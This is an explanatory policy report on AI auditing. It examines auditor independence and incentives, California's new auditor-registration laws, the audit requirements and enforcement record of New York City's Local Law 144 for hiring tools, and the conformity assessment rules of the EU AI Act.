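Large consultancies such as Deloitte, McKinsey and Accenture sell AI audits alongside other services. Smaller firms, including BABL AI, Eticas and Cathy O'Neil's company ORCAA, specialise in AI audits. Some law firms check whether a client's system complies with the law, and many technology companies have their own audit teams. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital, and warns that these influences are likely to shape what counts as an audit.

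External auditors include academics, civil-liberties groups and journalists at outlets such as ProPublica and The Markup. Some regulators also audit. For example, the UK's data protection regulator examines documents, interviews staff and gives the audited organisation one of four ratings, from high to very limited assurance.

### Which audits lead to change?

In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined audits by journalists, civil-society groups, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. For each field, they looked for documented consequences, such as a changed product, a fine or a new rule.

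Journalists were judged to have had the most impact. Reporting by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. Civil-society groups also got results, often in court. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction in Idaho against an algorithm's welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities.

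The effects of academic audits were often unclear. Only 14% of the abstracts of studies that audited a product, model or algorithm contained the word "accountability". The effects of consultancies' audits were harder to trace because much of that work is confidential.

Birhane and colleagues found that audits achieved more when they named a specific target, made specific demands and reached people who could act on them. These choices seemed to matter more than the type of auditor or whether the audit came before or after launch.

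The ranking of professions is weaker evidence than this advice because the comparison is uneven. Birhane and colleagues collected academic papers broadly but chose prominent organisations to represent journalism and civil society. Their search for papers also left out general journals such as *Science*, where Obermeyer and colleagues published the audit that led a hospital model's developer to work on a fix.

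### What auditors say they lack

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to AI audits. They interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit.

Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Many also had little power over what happened next:

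| Auditors' experience | Share |
|---|---|
| Had recommended changes that the operator did not make | 80% |
| Lacked a commitment from the operator to fix problems within a set time | 65% |
| Lacked the power to require changes before launch | 53% |
| Lacked access to the system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| Lacked the ability to publish a report | 37% |

Access depended on who employed the auditor. All in-house auditors had the data and technical access they needed, but 58% of commissioned auditors and 50% of external ones lacked it. External auditors were freer to publish. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods or results, only seven supplied any documentation, and four of the seven linked to results.

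Auditors ranked operators' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of the work as the two biggest barriers. Several interviewees blamed the unwillingness on fear of liability. Company lawyers may think it safer not to know whether a model discriminates, since a written finding could become evidence in a lawsuit. External auditors also have legal worries. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivered advertisements.

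The survey is now old, and 90 of the 152 responses came from the United States. The auditors who replied may also be unusually critical of their field. But many of their complaints are about contracts and legal powers, which better testing methods would not change.

### When the client chooses the auditor

HireVue, a company that sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from ORCAA and set its scope. According to Raji and colleagues, ORCAA reviewed documents about only one of the company's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings. The company announced that it would stop analysing candidates' faces, but Birhane and colleagues note that the announcement came only after a privacy group complained to the Federal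 Trade Commission.

An honest auditor can still produce a misleading result when the vendor helps decide what is audited. If a vendor with ten products requests an audit of only the best one, the report may be accurate while the vendor's advertisement implies that all ten passed. Pymetrics also helped choose the questions for the audit it funded.

Auditors also depend on getting future work. O'Neil told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that if she demanded disclosure, clients "simply won't hire me". An audit firm that often gives its clients failing results may lose them to a more lenient competitor, even if no client ever asks for a favourable report.

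Raji and colleagues reviewed evidence from other industries:

- Car owners who could choose their own inspector tended to choose lenient ones.
- In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before.
- Consultants who advised on chief executives' pay recommended higher salaries if they also sold the company other services.
- In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them instead of the factories they inspected.

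The trial, in the Indian state of Gujarat, is the strongest of these because it chose at random which factories came under the new arrangement. That arrangement also assigned auditors at random and had some of their readings checked, so the source of payment may not explain the whole improvement. None of this evidence comes from AI audits, but an AI auditor who depends on the client for repeat business has much the same incentive as a car inspector.

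Changing auditors regularly could reduce the problem, but a new auditor may need months to understand how a bank's systems fit together. The evidence on compulsory rotation in financial auditing is mixed.

### Why financial auditing works differently

Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too. Enron, a US energy company, paid Arthur Andersen for auditing and consulting while overstating its profits by $1.5 billion. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

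Financial auditors need a licence. They must not help prepare the accounts they audit, and the partner in charge must change periodically. Regulators can fine auditors or ban them from the industry, and investors can sue over a misleading audit. Raji and colleagues cite research suggesting that inspections by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board improved audit quality partly by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

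Raji and colleagues compared ten US schemes for third-party audits and inspections, covering products from organic food to medical devices. In six of them, the audited business chooses and pays the auditor, but all six require the auditor to be accredited. A company that commissions an AI audit can usually hire anyone, accredited or not. Even a licence is not enough without someone to check the work, since Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had licensed accountants.

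### Proposals for outside oversight

Raji and colleagues want an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board could set rules on independence, discipline auditors who broke them and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. A regulator or accrediting body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay the fee. If companies paid into the fund and the board assigned the work, auditors would no longer need to please clients to get more work.

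They consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. They would model a solution on the face-recognition testing run by NIST, the US standards institute, in which companies make their models available through a special interface without handing them over. Academics, journalists, law firms and public-interest groups could all qualify for access, and anyone who sold a company's secrets would lose their credentials. Auditors would file their reports in a register, with summaries available to the public or to approved readers. A national system for reporting harm would help regulators decide what to audit.

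Accreditation is unpopular with many of the people it would affect. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 95% of respondents thought the law should require audits, but formal accreditation was among their lowest priorities. The researchers warn that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or shut out independent investigators. A reasonable compromise would be to require it for compulsory audits and privileged access, while leaving anyone free to test a system from outside and publish the results.

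In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) focus instead on the problem of written standards going out of date. They point out that in less than a year ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and became able to interpret and produce images. A standard written for the original version would not have covered these abilities.

They therefore propose a permanent board that keeps revising how auditors work, as similar bodies do in accounting, aviation and nuclear power. Auditors would test the finished product and also examine how a company develops its systems and whether staff feel able to raise safety problems. People affected by the systems would have a continuing say. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that such a body could fine auditors, and suggests checking their work by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

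Manheim and colleagues draw their examples mostly from powerful general-purpose models. A bank's model for predicting loan defaults may use methods that have barely changed in a decade, so a fixed standard would stay suitable for longer. The argument against fixed standards is stronger for a hiring tool built on a language model, because the supplier may replace the model several times a year.

### Could standards come too early?

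A standard can also do harm if lawmakers adopt it before auditors know which methods work. If a 2020 law had made that year's pymetrics audit the official method, vendors could have met the standard while their tools produced the gaps that Bommasani and colleagues later found among real applicants. They would also have had little reason to pay for a better test than the law required.

Auditors disagree about how precisely regulation should define an audit. In Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents wanted regulation to define explicitly what an audit involves, while 53% preferred it to give only standards and guidelines. O'Neil worried that a legal definition would be too narrow. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran another audit firm, expected a loose requirement to attract disingenuous businesses. Accounting research cited by Raji and colleagues partly supports O'Neil's concern, since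 overly detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement.

Verma and colleagues find that the few existing frameworks for AI audits differ in scope, measures and method, so two audits of the same system may not be comparable. In one study of food safety, inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

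The objection applies mainly to testing methods. Rules that bar auditors from assessing their own work, or require them to disclose what they could not examine, will still make sense if someone invents a better measure of bias. Lawmakers could therefore set these rules first and let a standards board revise the tests.

### What does an ISO certificate cover?

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, assesses their risks and possible effects on people, and chooses controls. It must also carry out internal audits and correct failures. An outside certifier checks whether the organisation meets these requirements.

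The standard does not set a minimum accuracy or impact ratio. Suppose a vendor's procedure is to test its sepsis model every year and have a manager review the result. The certifier can check that the test and the review took place. The vendor could keep its certificate even if the model performed poorly, provided it dealt with the result as its procedures require. A hospital considering the model should ask for the test results as well as the certificate, and check that the certificate covers the part of the company that makes the model.

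ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires these bodies to be impartial and forbids them to advise clients on the systems they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements, including what a certifier's staff need to know. The client still chooses and pays the certifier, but a national accreditation body can check the certifier's work, which is more oversight than most AI auditors have.

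### California's two audit laws

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 regulates auditors in general, and SB 813 creates a more select group called independent verification organisations.

Both laws define a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system needs for compliance with state law. Both also define an auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party. Under these definitions, a journalist who tests a hiring tool for a news story would probably not need to register. It is less clear whether a commissioned test that only measures a model's impact ratio counts as a covered audit.

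Under AB 1405, the state's Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), includes these rules:

- Auditors may accept reasonable pay from the client but may not have another interest that would be expected to impair their independence.
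- They may not audit a system or process that they materially designed, developed or operated.
- An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.
- A firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- The report must describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access.
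- Auditors must keep their supporting records for at least ten years.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law drops that restriction, so an auditor can hope for a job offer from the client as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting largely by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board handles complaints against them.

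Under SB 813, the agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. These organisations must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. They can charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result. No company has to hire one. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but does not decide the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

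A June 2026 draft of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write audit standards and review them at least once a year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The commission would have been similar to the board that Manheim and colleagues proposed. The final law instead directs the agency to consider existing standards, consult working groups and revise its criteria regularly.

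| | Financial audit of a US listed company | Typical commissioned AI audit | Covered AI audit in California from 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The client | The client | The client |
| Who may do the work? | Licensed accountants | Anyone | Registered auditors |
| Who checks the auditor? | The PCAOB inspects audit firms | Usually nobody | The agency can investigate complaints |
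| Who receives the report? | Investors and the public | Whoever the client chooses | The client, with no general duty to publish |

Supporters argued that California needed credible outside checks while standards were still developing. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, wanted independent experts to write standards that could adapt as the technology changed. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, called the two bills a "thoughtful and durable framework", and OpenAI supported both.

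The Business Software Alliance (BSA) argued that the bills put "the cart before the horse" because the infrastructure for AI auditing did not yet exist. It wanted California to build on national and international standards instead of adding its own rules. BSA (2025) had also called the auditing field immature in a letter about an earlier version of AB 1405.

The final laws partly address this objection. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing ones where practicable. BSA's concern about immaturity remains, because AB 1405 sets no examination for auditors. The firm must make sure its staff have the necessary skills, and the register must state that registration is not an endorsement. AB 1405 therefore does more to limit conflicts of interest than to prove that an auditor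 is competent.

### What do audits cost, and how many auditors are there?

Public evidence on audit prices is scarce. The $104,465 that pymetrics paid for its 2020 audit covered a research project on one vendor's tool and may not be typical. A vendor with 100 customers could recover that sum by charging each about $1,045, but a hospital that built its own model would have to pay the whole amount.

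Financial reporting suggests how much a mature audit system can cost. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which listed companies spent an average of $2.2 million complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's reporting requirements. That figure covers more than the auditor's fee, and auditing one hiring tool should cost far less. But a small company would struggle to afford requirements on that scale.

Nobody knows how many qualified AI auditors there are, partly because the field has no agreed qualification. The 438 people Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified included researchers, campaigners and regulators, and the list will have missed some auditors. California's register will provide a better count from 2029, but only of auditors who do covered audits there, and it will include weak auditors as well as good ones.

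## Did compulsory hiring audits in New York City work?

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, while California will not start registering AI auditors until 2029. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) says the law made the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Researchers and a state auditor have since checked how employers, auditors and the city responded.

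### What the law requires

The City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) in November 2021. It bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. The law applies to jobs at an office in the city, even part-time, and to remote jobs attached to one. It does not apply to software that searches for people who have not yet applied.

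Employers must publish a summary of the latest audit on their websites. At least ten business days before using a tool, they must also tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and what it will assess. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Applicants cannot sue under this law, but they can sue for discrimination under other laws.

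The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law but does not approve auditors. The employer or the vendor can choose any auditor who did not help develop, distribute or use the tool and who has no job with, or financial interest in, either company.

### How the rules calculate bias

Under DCWP's rules, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratios from selection rates if a tool selects people or sorts them into groups. If a tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The impact ratio then compares these shares, which the rules call scoring rates. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

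The rules illustrate the second method with a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". These are some of the results:

| Group | Applicants | Scored above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

An employer with these results could keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. DCWP confirms in its guidance that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, but reminds employers that other discrimination laws still apply.

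An earlier draft of the rules compared groups' average scores, so the ratio would have depended on the scoring scale. If men average 80 and women 60, the ratio is 0.75. Adding 100 points to everyone's score would raise it to 0.89 without changing anyone's rank. Comparing the share of each group that scores above the median avoids this problem, but it can miss differences among the top scorers, and few employers interview everyone in the top half. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The audit ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 7% for men and 3% for women, and the ratio is 0.43.

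### What the audit leaves out

The required tests cover only race, ethnicity and sex. Auditors do not have to look at age or disability, although a timed online game could easily disadvantage older or disabled applicants. Auditors also do not have to validate the tool.

An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This exception was meant to avoid distorted results from small samples, but a percentage is a poor test of whether a sample is too small. An auditor could exclude a group of 1,900 in a set of 100,000 applicants, even though a group that size is easily large enough to test. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The rules still require the summary to give an excluded group's size and selection rate, so a reader should be able to calculate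 the missing ratio.

Leaving out applicants who did not state their race or sex is a bigger gap. DCWP does not let auditors infer these traits with methods such as BISG, so auditors only report how many people they left out. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They concluded that many tools could breach the four-fifths rule once the missing people are taken into account.

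Suppose an employer selected 180 of 400 Black applicants and 200 of 400 white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Another 200 applicants gave no race. If 100 of them were Black and 100 were white, and the employer selected 10 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white applicants in this group, the true ratio across all applicants would be 0.73.

Auditors can use test data only when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, but DCWP has not defined that term. Its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where the data came from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that employers may also exclude some of their records, such as those from a particular period, if they disclose the exclusion.

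### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". That could have included most software that scores applicants, but DCWP's rules gave the phrase a narrow meaning. An employer is covered only if it does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single factor
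- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement

The first draft also covered employers that used the output to "modify" a conclusion, and the final version dropped that word. But DCWP widened another part of the definition, so that more kinds of software count as machine learning or AI.

Whether an employer needs an audit therefore depends on how it uses a tool, which outsiders cannot see. Suppose two retailers buy the same CV-scoring software. One gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between experience and a written test, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each, so it doesn't. Few recruiters work to exact percentages, and an employer that wants to avoid an audit can say that its staff treat the score as one factor among many. DCWP does not have to approve the employer's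 decision that it doesn't need an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it.

### A search of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to search employers' websites as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students did not submit applications. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

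| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With none open at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 95% of employers with no published report may not all have broken the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is not covered. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have put the report where the students could not find it, or decided not to publish it. An employer with no posted notice may have sent one to applicants by email or post. Only some of these explanations involve a violation, and an outsider cannot tell which is true, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

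Employers' replies suggest that the narrow definition matters, since 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them. Only a small share of the sample replied, and employers that knew they were breaking the law were probably less likely to do so. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

Later searches also found few audits. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that around 25 companies had audits by September 2024 and that the city had taken no enforcement action. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report said more than 98% of them used applicant tracking software. The law does not cover all such software, so the gap does not show how many companies violated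 it.

Applicants who look for an audit may learn little from it. The students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and none of the reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. New York has no central register of audits. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that companies often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the record of how the tool had performed a year earlier.

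### Good results and missing reports

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but this may understate how often audits find bad results, because employers choose whether to publish and have a strong reason to hide a bad result. A rejected applicant's lawyer can use a published ratio of 0.6 in court, while an employer that keeps the report private risks a fine only if someone finds out.

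Interviews with auditors support this suspicion. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues spoke to 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Some told them that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with two ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

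Auditors also struggled to do the work. The law places its duties on employers, so the vendors that hold the models do not have to cooperate. Interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues identified four roles that auditors played, each with its own services. Some auditors wanted to help clients reduce bias, but the law required only a report from them.

Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of auditing, and blamed industry lobbying for the narrow definition. Their evidence is limited because they sent only 42 invitations and some auditors with published audits declined. Some of the researchers had also taken part in the public consultation on the rules, so they were not neutral. But auditors earn money from the law, which makes their criticism of it more convincing. In *What we learned while automating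 bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also report problems with the law's data requirements, its coverage of demographic groups and its impact ratios. They write from an audit firm that has built software for these audits.

### One audit for many employers

Vendors commonly arrange a single audit for all their customers. The rules let an auditor combine records from several employers, and an employer can rely on the result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Under DCWP's guidance, the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of job. Wright and colleagues found 18 reports but only 13 different documents, because some employers had posted the same report as their vendor.

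Combining employers' records can hide one employer's results. Suppose ten employers use a tool, and each has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. At nine of them, half the men and half the women pass. At the tenth, half the men but a quarter of the women pass, a ratio of 0.50. In the combined records, 50% of men and 47.5% of women pass, so all ten employers can publish a ratio of 0.95. Pooling positions caused the same problem in the pymetrics records.

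There is a reasonable case for pooling, because a company that hires 20 people a year may never have enough applicants for a useful test, and a new customer has no records at all. Pooling also spreads the cost. These arguments don't apply to a large employer with thousands of applicants, yet the rules let that employer rely on the pooled figure too. A better rule would let companies publish the pooled result but require them to publish their own results as well for each job with enough applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that many audits did not make clear how the auditor had combined the data.

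### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller audited how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17, according to an IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. This shows that DCWP's reviews missed most of the problems a second reviewer could find. Some companies may have had more than one problem, so the count doesn't establish that over half of them were breaking the law.

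DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. The auditors made 12 test calls to 311, the city's information line, to test how complaints were handled. Operators sent nine of the calls to the wrong place.

Better call handling would help, but applicants would still have little reason to call. Most people learn that software screened them only if the employer sends a notice. An employer that has decided the law does not apply will not send one, so the applicants with the best grounds for complaint are the least likely to know they have them.

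DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### What the city changed in 2026

The clearest changes in 2026 were to DCWP. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. His strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff, and that a new Research and Analytics Division will help it with complex investigations. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

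The city also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including hiring tools, affect employees. The law does not change what auditors must test. The city's rules website still lists DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) as the adopted rule.

More staff could significantly improve compliance among employers that accept they are covered but publish late, incompletely or not at all. Investigators will have more trouble with employers that claim to be outside the law, because they would have to establish how much weight recruiters gave to a score. Records would help them do this. An employer that received 5,000 applications and interviewed only people who scored above 70 would find it hard to argue that the score was a minor factor.

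### Was the idea wrong, or the law?

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Too few employers publish results to show a trend, and the city has no record of selection rates from before the law. Some employers have stopped using hiring software for jobs in the city, which Wright and colleagues see as a sign that the law makes companies think about whether they need the software. This may not help applicants, because the recruiters who replace the software can also be biased, and no law requires an audit of them.

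The record is strong evidence against letting companies decide whether they need an audit and then exposing the honest ones to legal risk. It is much weaker evidence against compulsory audits in general, because New York never required most users of hiring software to get them. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would cover some tools that do little harm, but an inspector could tell whether the law applied to a tool by looking at the product. They also want employers to file audits in a standard format in one public register.

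Deciding what should follow a bad result is harder. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any figure would be arbitrary. A strict minimum would also catch small employers whose low ratio was due to chance. Legislators could instead protect employers from lawsuits based on their published audits, which would encourage honesty but could leave rejected applicants with no remedy. A compromise would be to require any employer with a low and statistically significant ratio to publish a validation study and explain why it did not choose a fairer tool. This would still allow employers to defend a good test.

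## What does the EU AI Act require, and from when?

The EU's AI Act will require the provider of a hiring tool to control the tool's risks, examine its data and keep detailed records, whereas New York's law requires one calculation. Neither law sets a minimum impact ratio, and most hiring tools can go on sale under the Act without any outside check. The Act's duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring and credit tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

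### Which systems are high-risk?

An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses. In employment, the list covers software that filters applications, evaluates candidates, or helps decide promotions and dismissals. In finance, it covers systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy, except those that detect fraud. It also covers systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance. In health, it includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples.

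A system can also be high-risk because it is a product that EU law requires an outside body to check, or a safety component of one. Software that helps doctors diagnose patients usually meets this test. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, clarifies that a component used only for convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. A scanner feature that limits a patient's radiation dose would count, but one that files images faster normally would not.

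Some systems on the list of uses are exempt because they pose no significant risk. A provider can claim this exemption if its system:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves work that a person has already finished
- looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
- prepares material for a later assessment

Software that converts every CV to the same layout could qualify for the exemption. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate people automatically, so software that scores applicants could not qualify.

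The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption, much as employers in New York decide whether the law covers their tools. But an EU provider has to document its assessment before the system goes on sale, show it to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. Inspectors will therefore have a list of companies that have claimed the exemption, which New York lacks. The 2026 amendment removed the summary of the provider's reasons, among other things, from the database entry, so outsiders will see that a provider has claimed the exemption but not why.

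### What can an auditor check?

The Act states its requirements in general terms, so an auditor has to turn each one into a test. For a CV-scoring tool that a retailer has bought from a vendor, the tests might be:

| Requirement | What the auditor can check | A finding that would count against the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Whether each foreseeable harm has a test, a remedy and a person responsible | Customers have complained about low scores for people with career breaks, but the risk file does not mention them |
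| Data governance | Where the training data came from, who is missing from it, and how the vendor looked for bias | Few of the past applicants were over 50, and nobody tested the results for that age group |
| Technical documentation | Whether the documents describe the version on sale | The vendor has changed the model twice since writing them |
| Logging | Whether 50 rejected applicants' scores can be traced to a date and model version | The logs do not show which version scored six of them |
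| Human oversight | Whether recruiters can understand a score and overrule it | The screen hides everyone below the cut-off |
| Accuracy and robustness | Whether the accuracy stated in the instructions holds up when the auditor repeats the test | The same CV gets a different score as a PDF |
| Quality management system | Whether the vendor followed its own procedures for the latest update | The update went live before testing finished |

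None of these requirements has a numerical pass mark. For example, training data must be sufficiently representative, and accuracy must be appropriate to the system's purpose. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.7 would not automatically fail, but the vendor would have to show how it looked for bias and what it did about any it found. The retailer could still face a claim under discrimination law.

If the vendor built its tool on another company's language model, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendment, a company that breaks this rule can be fined. This gives vendors more leverage over suppliers that refuse to share evidence, but it does not give the retailer or its auditor a direct right to see the model.

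### How a hiring tool and an imaging device reach the market

The vendor of the CV-scoring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical documentation with the rules for high-risk systems, and confirms that it developed the tool as documented. It could organise this work with a procedure such as *capAI*. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database. Providers of credit and insurance models follow the same route. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can require assessment by a notified body.

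If the developer of the hip-fracture detector tested in Australia wanted to sell it in the EU, a notified body would have to assess it against the AI requirements as part of the ordinary medical device procedure. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data, and can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the developer's. If other methods are not enough, it can ask to inspect the model's parameters. Few commissioned auditors have this much access. After the assessment, the notified body returns for periodic audits.

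| | CV-scoring tool | Hip-fracture detector |
|---|---|---|
| Why is it high-risk? | Recruitment is a listed use | It is a medical device that needs an outside check |
| Who assesses it? | The vendor | A notified body |
| Who sees the full technical file? | The vendor, and authorities on request | The developer and the notified body, and authorities on request |
| When do the rules apply? | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

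Some software falls into both classes. An app that sorts emergency patients by urgency may also be a medical device, and its provider would then follow the medical device procedure.

Notified bodies must be able to carry out independent, objective and impartial assessments, according to WilmerHale's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024). The developer chooses and pays the notified body, but a national authority must approve and monitor it. Bodies that already assess medical devices can also check the AI requirements if they have shown that they meet certain conditions, including independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

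### What happens after the sale?

Every provider of a high-risk system must have a plan for post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing evidence of how the system performs in use. The hiring tool's vendor could ask its customers for monthly scores and hiring decisions, and investigate if the results drift from those in its technical file. The 2020 audit of pymetrics included no such follow-up. The European Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

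Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. They must describe how they will use it, whom it could affect and harm, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the national authority but do not need its approval.

This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of the listed credit and insurance systems. A public hospital that uses the CV-scoring tool to hire nurses would have to assess it, but a supermarket chain that uses the same tool would not. The hospital would not have to assess its fracture detector, because the duty covers only systems on the list of uses. Deployers can reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires.

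### Why did the dates move?

The rules for listed uses were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union adopted its amending regulation on 8 July, and it came into force on 27 July. The regulation postponed the rules for listed uses by 16 months and those for products by a year. It gives two main reasons: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

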